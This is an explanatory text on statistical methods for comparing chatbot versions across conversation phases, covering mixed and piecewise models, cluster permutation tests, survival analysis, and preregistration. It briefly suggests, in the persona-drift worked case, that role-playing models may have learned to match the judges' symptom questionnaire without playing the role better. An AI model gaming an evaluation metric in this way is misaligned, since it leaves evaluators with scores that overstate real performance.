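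A slope suits a steady change but can miss other kinds. For example, a dip confined to exchanges 7 to 9 of a 15-exchange conversation leaves the slope unchanged. MedCalc's *Analysis of Serial Measurements*, a handbook from a maker of statistical software, warns that a group's average curve may match no individual's. If several chatbot conversations each collapse suddenly, but at different exchanges, their average declines smoothly. For a question about delay, CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/Auc*, a guide from a Cambridge research unit, suggests comparing how long each subject takes to reach a particular value. *Repeated measures in clinical trials*, by Senn, Stevens and Chaturvedi, proposes fitting a line forced through the starting point as a compromise between trend and average.

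### One model for every score

A mixed model does both stages at once, using every score:

score = β₀ + β₁ × arm + β₂ × time + β₃ × (arm × time) + u₀ + u₁ × time + e

Here arm is 0 for version A and 1 for version B. Time is the number of steps since the first scored exchange, so it runs from 0 to 4. The table gives the estimates for the ten invented conversations.

| Term | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
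| β₀ | A's average at the first scored exchange | 61.2 |
| β₁ | B's lead over A at that exchange | −2.3 |
| β₂ | A's average change per step | −0.1 |
| β₃ | How much more B changes per step than A | +1.9 |
| u₀ | How far a conversation starts from its arm's average | standard deviation 9.4 |
| u₁ | How far its slope is from its arm's average slope | standard deviation 0.9 |
| e | What is left over at each exchange | standard deviation 1.6 |

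The arm × time coefficient, β₃, measures how B's lead changes during the conversation, so testing it extends the early-versus-late interaction test to all the exchanges. The arm coefficient, β₁, measures B's lead only at time zero, though it is easily misread as B's overall advantage. If the evaluator counted time from the last exchange instead, β₁ would change from −2.3 to +5.3 and β₃ would stay the same.

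With complete, evenly spaced scores like these, the model gives the same estimate and standard error for β₃ as the t-test on slopes. The model is more useful when conversations differ in length, because it can use the scores from unfinished ones. It then assumes that, given the arm and the recorded scores, whether a user leaves is unrelated to how the conversation would have continued. This assumption fails if a user leaves because of a bad reply that nobody scored.

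Leaving out u₁ is a serious mistake because it amounts to assuming that every conversation in an arm has the same true slope. Real differences in slope then become part of the ordinary noise between exchanges, which is another form of counting exchanges as if they were conversations. In the invented data, leaving out u₁ lowers the p-value for β₃ from 0.018 to below 0.0001.

The model above also assumes that each arm changes in a straight line. Adding time² and arm × time² lets each arm follow a single smooth curve. Giving each exchange its own average allows any shape, but it needs many more estimates and brings back the question of which exchange to test. A piecewise model joins straight lines at bends called knots. It suits an evaluation where something changes at a known point, such as a reminder after exchange 4. Placing the knot where the graph seems to bend gives an evaluator the same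 freedom to produce a false finding as moving a phase boundary.

MDRC's *Individual Growth Modeling*, written for education researchers, recommends models of this kind because they can describe straight or curved change without a separate test at each point in time. *Growth Curve Analysis and Visualization Using R* says that analysts who use separate time windows must choose between more data per window and finer timing.

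### The persona-drift study as a worked case

Leins and colleagues had language models play students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but the models gradually drifted out of the role. The researchers used a piecewise mixed model to test ways of slowing this drift. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, with 200 in each of six arms, and AI judges rated the symptoms from 0 to 54 at seven checkpoints.

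One of the six arms got no intervention. Two got the full role description again, and two got a short reminder to remember the role. Within each pair, one arm got this text on a fixed schedule and the other got it whenever the rating had moved far enough from its starting value. In the sixth arm, a monitoring model compared the ratings with the intended symptoms and wrote a specific instruction for the next reply.

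No intervention could affect the ratings before checkpoint 3, so the researchers put the knot at checkpoint 2. They also compared five shapes on the conversations without intervention, and this one fitted best by two standard criteria that penalise extra terms. A straight line fitted much worse. Going by the published averages, ratings in those conversations fell by roughly 8 points between the first two checkpoints and then by about 2.4 points at each later one.

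The main tests compared the slopes after the knot:

| Intervention | Slope per checkpoint | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.39 | |
| Full role, fixed schedule | −1.56 | 35% |
| Reminder, fixed schedule | −1.86 | 22% |
| Full role, when drifting | −1.47 | 38% |
| Reminder, when drifting | −1.74 | 27% |
| Specific instruction, when drifting | −0.32 | 87% |

All five reductions were significant after a Bonferroni correction for five tests (p < 0.001). However, the monitor corrected the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored, so the 87% may reflect role-playing models that learned to match the questionnaire without playing the student any better.

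Leins and colleagues grouped their tests into families by the question each test addressed. The five comparisons against no intervention formed one family, and the three tests of timing, content and their combination formed another. As a stricter check, they compared all five interventions against no intervention at each of the seven checkpoints and corrected for all 35 tests together. No intervention differed significantly from no intervention at the first two checkpoints, when none could yet have had an effect. The specific instructions made a significant difference at every checkpoint from the third onward.

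They found no evidence that waiting for drift beat a fixed schedule (p = 0.77 after correction). The decline was 0.11 points per checkpoint slower with adaptive timing (95% confidence interval from 0.08 faster to 0.29 slower), which rules out an advantage of much more than 1.5 points over the five steps after the knot. This null result is far more informative than a non-significant phase with 20 conversations per arm.

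But this result is about the average slope. Adaptive timing was significantly better at checkpoints 4 and 6, just before the fixed schedule's next prompt. The fixed schedule's last prompt came right before checkpoint 7, so its scores rose at the end. A rough calculation, not in the paper but based on its published averages, suggests that this flattened the fixed-schedule slopes by about 0.2 points per checkpoint, twice the estimated difference. If the conversations had stopped at checkpoint 6, adaptive timing might well have looked better.

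The study also shows how easily significance changes when the sample shrinks. When the researchers analysed strong and moderate symptoms separately, fixed-schedule reminders slowed drift significantly for strong symptoms (by 0.63 points per checkpoint, p = 0.005) but not for moderate ones (0.44, p = 0.058). The researchers suggest that reminders may be too vague for subtler behaviour. But comparing the two estimates directly, using the published figures, gives a p-value of about 0.5, which is little evidence that the effects differ.

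The paper calls its main tests prespecified, but its description of the statistics cites no preregistration. The researchers also chose the shape of the curve using the conversations without intervention, which were also the comparison for every other arm. That probably did little harm, because the design determined the knot's position and the differences were large.

### Finding a stretch of exchanges where the versions differ

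Sometimes an evaluator has no idea when a difference might appear. A cluster-based permutation test searches the whole conversation and corrects for the search. Maris and Oostenveld set out the method for brain recordings in *Nonparametric statistical testing of EEG- and MEG-data* (2007). FieldTrip's *Cluster-based permutation tests on event-related fields*, a tutorial for a widely used software toolbox, gives the steps, which carry over to conversations like this:

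1. Compare the arms at every exchange with a t-test.
2. Keep the exchanges where t passes a threshold, such as 2.02 in either direction for 20 conversations per arm.
3. Join neighbouring exchanges that passed in the same direction into clusters.
4. Add up the t-values in each cluster and note the largest total, ignoring its sign.
5. Shuffle the version labels among whole conversations, repeat steps 1 to 4, and record the largest total each time.
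6. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose largest total is at least as large as the real one.

If B leads at exchanges 10 to 14 with t-values of 2.1, 2.4, 2.9, 2.3 and 2.2, the cluster's total is 11.9. A few isolated chance results rarely add up to that much, so the test is good at detecting a modest difference that lasts several exchanges. It is worse than the maximum-statistic correction at detecting a large difference at one exchange.

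The evaluator may then conclude that the versions differ, but not that the difference runs from exchange 10 to exchange 14. Strictly, the test assesses only whether both versions' scores come from the same distribution. FieldTrip's *How NOT to interpret results from a cluster-based permutation test* advises against reporting "a significant cluster" between two time points, because the edges depend on the threshold and the amount of data. Suppose B's true lead at exchange 9 is four points and scores have a standard deviation of 10. With 20 conversations per version, t would typically be about 1.3, too low for exchange 9 to join the cluster. With 60 per version, it would be about 2.2, and the difference would seem to start earlier although neither version had changed.

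Sassenhagen and Draschkow, in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data do not establish significance*, warned brain researchers against using these tests to claim when an effect begins. In their simulations, the first significant point usually came after the effect began, but in more than 20% of runs it came before. Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, also found that they tend to place the onset too late. The tests still did fairly well compared with methods that give a p-value for each time point, but an algorithm designed to find a change point did better than all of these.

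Rousselet also explains why computing a p-value at every point wouldn't solve the problem. Saying that a difference starts at exchange 10 means that there was none before and a lasting one afterwards, and separate tests can't establish that change.

*The Cluster Depth Tests* (2021) describes a cluster test that gives a p-value for each point inside a cluster, but the procedure discards any cluster that begins at the first time point. That makes sense for a brain recording that starts before the person sees anything. Two chatbots, however, can differ as early as their first reply, so the procedure could discard a real difference between them.

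### When the question is how long a conversation stays safe

In a safety evaluation, the natural summary of a conversation is often the exchange at which the chatbot first fails. In some conversations the chatbot never fails, and in others the user leaves before a failure could happen. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study time to death or relapse, can still use these conversations as evidence that the chatbot had not failed by the last exchange.

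Take ten conversations with one chatbot. Three first fail at exchanges 4, 7 and 12, two users leave after exchanges 5 and 9 without a failure, and five conversations reach exchange 15 safely. The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies the share that survives each failure among those still under observation:

9/10 × 7/8 × 5/6 = 0.66

An estimated 34% of conversations would fail by exchange 15. Counting three failures in ten conversations gives 30%, which wrongly treats the two unfinished conversations as safe to the end. Dropping those two gives 38% but ignores the safe exchanges they contained. The method assumes that users who leave would have been as likely to meet a failure as those who stay.

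An evaluator can plot the estimated share of conversations still safe at each exchange for both versions and compare the whole curves with one test, usually the log-rank test. The curves count early failures at every later point, so they avoid the distortion in phase-by-phase failure rates, which are based in later phases on only the smaller, selected group of conversations that have not yet failed.

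The power of a survival analysis depends on the number of failures rather than the number of conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one version fails at twice the other's rate, a log-rank test needs 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 2)² ≈ 65 failures in total. Two arms of 20 conversations can produce at most 40. Survival analysis therefore suits large automated safety tests much better than small ones. It also seems rare in this field. Schessl found one example, a 2025 paper by Li and colleagues, among the flagged records of a large literature search.

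### Letting the phases inform each other

An evaluator may still need an estimate for each phase, perhaps because different teams work on the opening and the ending. A hierarchical Bayesian model can provide these estimates. It assumes that the true phase differences vary around a common average, and it pulls noisier estimates further towards that average. Hong and colleagues used the same idea to combine their five laboratory tasks.

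In the original coaching evaluation, B led by 1, 4 and 7 points in the three phases, each with a standard error of about 3.2, or a variance of 10. If the phases have a correlation of 0.5, half of that variance shifts all three leads together. Only the other half, 5, makes the phases look different from each other. Suppose the true leads vary between phases with a standard deviation of 2, or a variance of 4. Each lead then keeps this share of its distance from the average:

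4 / (4 + 5) = 0.44

| Phase | Observed lead | Lead after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Early | +1 | +2.7 |
| Middle | +4 | +4.0 |
| Late | +7 | +5.3 |

The apparent growth from early to late falls from 6 points to 2.7. With no prior opinion about the overall average, the 95% interval for the late lead runs from about −0.3 to 10.9, compared with 0.6 to 13.4 in the separate analysis. The model makes the late lead less striking without correcting its p-value.

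The weak point is the assumed standard deviation of 2. It happens to match the best estimate from the data, since the three observed leads have a variance of 9 and noise accounts for 5, which leaves 4. But three phases give very little information about how much phases vary. A standard 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from zero to almost 19 points, so the strength of the shrinkage depends largely on the evaluator's prior assumption. With a standard deviation of 1 the late lead would be 4.5, and with 5 it would be 6.5. An honest report would show the late lead under several assumed standard deviations.

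A model of the whole conversation can apply the same principle to neighbouring exchanges. In *Precise temporal localisation of M/EEG effects with Bayesian generalised additive multilevel models*, Nalborczyk and Bürkner fit a smooth curve to brain recordings, penalise it for bending too much, and estimate the probability at each moment that one condition exceeds the other. In their tests, this located the start and end of an effect better than the usual alternatives, including cluster tests. Their simulated data had 20 people with 50 trials in each of two conditions and 250 time points per trial, whereas each coaching conversation is a single trial with 15 time points.

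### How much can ten or twenty conversations support?

A fair objection is that these models replace three simple tests with assumptions that a small evaluation can't check. Even with 1,200 conversations, Leins and colleagues got warnings from some fits. In a few, the data could not support every part of the random variation between conversations. They refitted those models without the correlation between starting level and slope, and the main estimates didn't change.

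The objection applies much more to some parts of a model than to others. Ten conversations per arm are enough to estimate the difference in average slope and its confidence interval, although a t-test has 80% power only if that difference is about 1.3 standard deviations or more. It is much harder to estimate how much true slopes vary. If that variance is a quarter of the noise variance in a single conversation's slope, the model will estimate it as zero in about 30% of evaluations, and then behave as if it had no u₁ term. The position of a knot, the shape of a curve and the variation between phases are even harder to estimate.

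The software's settings also matter more in small samples. Leins and colleagues used tests based on the normal distribution, which is harmless with hundreds of conversations per arm. For the ten invented conversations, the same approximation would give a p-value of 0.003 instead of 0.018. An evaluator with few conversations should use a method that adjusts for their number, such as Satterthwaite's or Kenward and Roger's, or simply run a t-test on the slopes.

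With 20 complete conversations per arm, a straight-line mixed model is reasonable if its result agrees with that t-test. If the two disagree, the evaluator should trust the t-test and find out why. With ten or fewer conversations per arm, or when nobody can say in advance what shape the change should take, a graph is usually a better way to report the result. The evaluator should plot every conversation as a thin line and, in a second panel, the difference between the arms at each exchange with its 95% interval. Each interval applies to only one exchange, so the evaluator should note in the caption that the first interval to exclude zero does not establish when a difference began.

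## What should be fixed before the data are collected?

Corrections, interaction tests and models of the whole conversation all rely on the evaluator choosing the analysis before seeing the results. Preregistration lets readers check this instead of having to take it on trust. The evaluator writes down the hypothesis and the analysis, files a dated copy with a registry such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, and only then collects the data.

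A plan that only names the coaching company's three phases allows twelve different findings, because either version could do better in any phase on either average level or change. A useful plan allows only one, by naming the version expected to do better, the phase and the measure.

### A model plan

Suppose the company wants to check B's late lead of seven points, and now has a reason to expect one: from exchange 11 onwards, A can no longer see the start of the conversation, while B can. It might register this plan:

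| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | B leads A in the late phase, and by more than in the early phase |
| Phases | Exchanges 1–5, 6–10 and 11–15, because A loses sight of the start of the conversation at exchange 11 |
| Measure | Average level of the judge's scores, not change within a phase |
| Unit of analysis | One conversation, with one average per phase |
| Primary outcome | Late average minus early average in each conversation |
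| Tests | Two-sided t-tests at the 5% threshold, comparing A and B on the primary outcome (the interaction test) and on the late average |
| Family and correction | The company will claim a late advantage only if both tests favour B, so it makes no correction. Every other comparison is exploratory |
| Early endings | Rerun technical failures once. Test only conversations that reach exchange 15. If more than 5% in either arm end early, make no phase claim and report the endings |
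| Sample size and stopping | 200 conversations per arm. No tests until all 400 have finished, and no additions afterwards |
| Simulated users | 400 new profiles, each used once and assigned to A or B at random. Model version and prompt attached |
| Judge | Exact model version, settings and prompt attached. The judge doesn't know which version it is scoring |
| Earlier work | The first 40 conversations, all analyses of them, and every user and judge prompt tried |

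Neither test is enough alone. B's lead could grow because B starts badly and catches up, and B could lead in the late phase because it leads throughout.

The rule for conversations that end early is easy to forget. A conversation that stops at exchange 8 has no late average, and an evaluator who decides how to handle it after seeing the scores can choose whichever option helps B. The 5% limit in the plan is a judgement, and another limit might be just as reasonable, but the company has to choose one before collecting the data.

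### How the current proposals differ

At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Vaccaro presented a preregistration template for experiments with AI agents. Researchers use it to record the exact model versions and settings, the full text of every prompt, the judge's model and prompt, the rules for excluding responses, and the main outcome and test. They also confirm that they have not started collecting data.

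Vaccaro also asks for a record of pilot runs, including how many prompts and models the researchers tried and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Someone who tried fifteen prompts may have kept the one that produced the expected pattern, though they may also have had good reasons for trying that many. Researchers can still adapt a study to its pilot if they register the rule for doing so first. For example, they might commit to adding 500 tokens of context if the model gets fewer than 20% of the pilot questions right.

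Ordinary preregistration relies on the data not existing yet, but anyone can query a released model at any time, so a researcher can try many prompts on it and then register the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes settling the procedure on current models, registering it with a rule for which future models qualify, and running the real test on the first qualifying model to come out.

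Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether people or AI had written 100 peer reviews from 2020, before AI reviews were a realistic possibility. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in 100 food diaries had fewer calories, and the second day was the correct answer about half the time. The researchers ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

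On the next model, 17 of 23 hacks failed in the review task and 32 of 44 failed in the diary task. In the team's preregistered run, six of seven failed. Researchers following the protocol would have waited a median of about 10 days for a new model.

The diary result is weaker evidence than it looks. A hundred tosses of a fair coin give 53 or more heads 31% of the time, and Thomas and colleagues note that a significant result needed 59%, which only two of their published rates reached. By a count of their table, 24% of all valid rates reached 53%, and 27% of the hacks reached it again on the next model. A hack's success on one model was therefore little help in predicting its success on the next. Many of these hacks may have been noise, and testing them on new diaries with the same model could have shown this.

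When the company compares two chatbots, it can use the next model as the judge or the simulated user, but not in place of version B, because B is the product it wants to know about.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a six-stage protocol for AI evaluations in general. Evaluators register their plan after the third stage, then run their pilots, and finish with a report that explains every departure from the plan. Vaccaro, Thomas and colleagues put the pilots before registration. Registering first lets readers see what the pilots changed, whereas readers of a study that pilots first depend on the researcher's own account of the pilots.

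PREP-Eval also lets evaluators explore the collected data and adjust the analysis before running it. For a phase claim, that would reopen the choice that registration was meant to settle, so the company should run the registered tests first. Carro and colleagues say the protocol is better suited to evaluations that others will rely on as evidence, such as audits, than to very urgent, routine or purely exploratory work.

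The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is guidance on automated evaluations from nine countries and the European Union. It endorses preregistration in its glossary, but its practical advice is about separating the data used for tuning from the data used for results. It advises evaluators to first look at two to five test items, then tune prompts and settings on 70–80% of the items and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final test. It also advises them to log each change, use a power analysis where possible and check AI judges against human scores. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results.

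With 40 conversations, that split would leave only four to six per arm for the final test. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of items matters more. With simulated users, the company can use all 40 conversations for exploration and generate new ones for the test.

### Does preregistration work?

If preregistration reduces false findings, preregistered studies should support their hypotheses less often than other studies do. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) made this comparison for research on psychic ability and summarised four earlier ones in psychology. Those four are in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019), *Preregistration in practice* (2024), and work by Scheel and colleagues and by Toth and colleagues. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) made the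 same comparison for sports science.

| Comparison | Positive results, preregistered | Positive results, not preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% |
| Scheel and colleagues | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | 48% | 66% |
| *Preregistration in practice* | about 68% | about 68% |
| Bennett and colleagues | 45.5% | 56.7% |
| Wiseman and Watt | 16% | 46.6% |

Five of the six comparisons found a gap in the same direction, but none randomly assigned studies to preregistration, and researchers who preregister may be more careful in other ways. None covered AI evaluations. Scheel and colleagues found the biggest gap, which was for registered reports, where a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data. The comparison that found no gap looked only at plans that researchers had filed with a registry themselves.

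Wiseman and Watt think outside scrutiny explains the difference. The registry they studied reviews every plan for a confirmatory study, asks for revisions to almost all of them, and doesn't let researchers withdraw a plan once testing has started. One registry isn't enough to confirm this explanation, but it is plausible, because a reviewer can ask which phase and which measure a vague plan refers to.

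Research on psychic ability is also an unusually good test of preregistration. If the ability does not exist, every supported hypothesis is a false positive, and about 5% should be supported by chance. The rate for preregistered hypotheses was 16%, which is far below 46.6% but still three times the rate expected by chance. Wiseman and Watt point out that preregistration doesn't fix problems such as poor randomisation, and that some registered studies had not reported results.

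Researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. *Comparing dream to reality* (2021) found that all but two of 27 preregistered psychology studies departed from their plans, and only one disclosed every departure. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, only 28% of the papers checked had no undisclosed departures. The review also describes an earlier check of psychology papers, in which only 18% had none. Undisclosed departures in that check were most common in the analysis and the exclusion rules, which are the parts of a plan that matter most for a phase claim. Bennett and colleagues found that 93 of 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis had registered a different one or none. Readers therefore have to compare the registration with the paper.

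Bennett and colleagues handled departures from their plan well. They had intended to analyse four tiers of journals separately, but the lowest tier had published too few articles, so they merged it with the next one. They explained why and published the original analysis in a supplement.

A researcher can also follow a bad plan faithfully. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021) argues that preregistration is neither necessary nor sufficient for sound statistics. For example, the coaching company could register a t-test that treats each exchange as independent and follow that plan exactly. If half the variation in scores lies between conversations, it would still get a false positive in about a quarter of its phase tests.

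Suppose the company finds a late lead by luck in a private pilot. If it registers that finding and tests it on new conversations, the false-positive rate is still 5%, because the luck doesn't carry over. Registration no longer protects against false positives if the company reuses the pilot conversations or hides failed attempts. For example, if the versions are equally good and the company registers ten studies privately, it has about a 22% chance of at least one significant result in B's favour, which it could then publish alone.

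Private pilots can also reveal a real difference that holds for only one prompt. New conversations with that prompt will confirm the difference, so readers will need the pilot record to know that B did no better with the other fourteen prompts.

### Room for exploration

Carro and colleagues argue that evaluators who preregister may still explore and change their plans, as long as they explain which decisions came later. They are replying to critics who worry that preregistration discourages researchers from following up surprises. In the registry that Wiseman and Watt studied, 45 of the 98 registered studies were exploratory.

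Vaccaro also argues that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are cheap and quick, because it is then so easy to keep searching for a result. This answers an objection from the economist John Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds.

Exploration is also less of a worry when conversations are cheap. The company can search its first 40 conversations however it likes, including by moving the phase boundaries and reading every transcript, and then pay for 400 more to test the best idea. With human users, those extra conversations could cost more than the answer is worth. In that case, the company should publish the late-phase lead as an exploratory result and leave the test to someone else.

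### Testing the late lead on fresh conversations

The company should plan its second evaluation to detect a smaller difference than the seven-point lead it first saw, because small studies produce significant results mainly when chance exaggerates the difference. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. About 97% of the originals had significant results, compared with 36% of the repeats, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large. Half the original lead, or 3.5 points, is therefore a reasonable planning figure, though the true difference could be even smaller.

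Half of seven is 3.5 points. With a standard deviation of 10, that makes d = 0.35, and the number of conversations per arm for 80% power at the 5% threshold is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.35² = 128

The t-test needs slightly more, about 130 per arm. If the company had planned for the full seven points, it would have run about 34 per arm and had only a 29% chance of detecting a true lead of 3.5 points.

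The model plan also requires B's lead to grow between the early and late phases. The lead grew by six points in the first evaluation, so the company plans for growth of three. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between a conversation's early and late averages.

| What the company wants to confirm | Planned difference | Conversations per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| B leads in the late phase | 3.5 points | 130 |
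| B's lead grows from early to late | 3 points | 176 |
| Both | 3.5 and 3 points | about 200 |

The correlation is a weak point in this calculation. If it is only 0.2, the growth test alone needs about 280 conversations per arm. The company can estimate the correlation from its first 40 conversations, but the estimate will be rough, so a cautious plan would assume a value towards the low end of the plausible range.

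An evaluation this large would also be informative if it found no late lead. With 200 conversations per arm and an observed late lead of zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −2 to 2 points, which excludes the 3.5-point lead assumed in planning.

The company should leave the original 40 conversations out of the new test, because it chose the late phase because of their results. If the versions are equally good, adding those conversations to the 400 new ones raises the chance of a significant late difference from 5% to about 9%, because the original conversations already contain a seven-point lead.

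### What the same simulated users can't test

The simplest replication is to rerun the original script with the same user profiles, prompts and judge. This tests whether the late lead came from chance variation in the conversations. It can't test whether the lead depends on those particular users or that judge, because both stay the same.

Suppose both evaluations use the same four user profiles, as AURA's did. Suppose also that B's true late lead averages zero across all possible users but varies between them with a standard deviation of 5 points. An evaluation with 200 conversations per arm would then find a significant late difference about 46% of the time, because four profiles often happen to suit one version better. A rerun with the same four would usually confirm the difference, even though it doesn't hold for users in general, so the model plan uses 400 new profiles.

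A judge's biases will also persist across reruns. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade documents that employees of the clothing retailer Gap had written with AI help. Longer documents tended to get higher scores (rank correlation 0.65), and adjusting for length reduced the main difference between groups by a third. If B's replies grow longer late in a conversation and the judge favors long replies, B will show a late lead in every rerun. Having people score a sample of early and late exchanges from both versions would help reveal this bias.

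The company can test more of the claim by changing one part of the evaluation at a time. It might use a different model to play the users, then a different judge, and eventually real people. Vaccaro recommends listing all these variations and the rule for combining them in advance, then reporting every variation so that the company can't present only those that agreed.

### Reporting a phase result that nobody predicted

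Many evaluators will already have a phase table and no registered prediction. They can still publish it, provided readers can see how they arrived at the result. For the first coaching evaluation, an honest summary might read:

> This phase analysis was exploratory. Over whole conversations, version B scored 4 points higher than version A (95% confidence interval −2.4 to 10.4). B's lead was 1 point in the early phase (−5.4 to 7.4), 4 points in the middle phase (−2.4 to 10.4) and 7 points in the late phase (0.6 to 13.4). The late p-value was 0.033, or about 0.10 after correction for three phases. B's lead grew by 6 points from the early phase to the late phase (−0.4 to 12.4). In the analysis of change within each phase, however, B lost 12 points relative to A during the late phase. The attached table gives all eight comparisons. No one predicted a late lead, and new conversations are needed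 to test it.

The summary covers every phase, including those with no significant difference, and reports the measure on which B did worse. It gives each phase's interval so that readers can see how much the intervals overlap. The AAIMES Network's post *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It also asks evaluators to disclose the judge's prompt and model version, and any relationship with the developer.

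The count of eight should include every comparison the company looked at, even informally. If nobody kept a record, the company should say so and list the choices it could have made, such as other boundaries or measures.

The wording should describe only what the company measured. The company can write "B scored higher in exchanges 11 to 15", but "B's memory improved its late replies" gives a cause that the evaluation didn't test. Words like "collapse" or "adaptation" can also suggest a cause. Random assignment of users can support a claim that the choice of version made a difference, but not a claim about which feature was responsible.

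Farach and colleagues give an example of this kind of reporting. They state that they did not preregister their study, and they separate planned decisions from later ones in an appendix. In one planned comparison, average document quality did not differ significantly between two kinds of AI training (p = 0.223), and 68% of the documents had the maximum score. They then compared the share of perfect scores, which was 77.0% with one kind of training and 61.8% with the other (p = 0.022). They label this result exploratory and show that the difference is no longer significant if the cut-off is lowered to 17 points out of 20.

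The paper's abstract, however, reports better documents "at the top of the distribution" without mentioning that the planned comparison found no significant difference or that the researchers chose the cut-off afterwards. Many readers see only the abstract, so an exploratory phase result needs to be labelled as exploratory there too.
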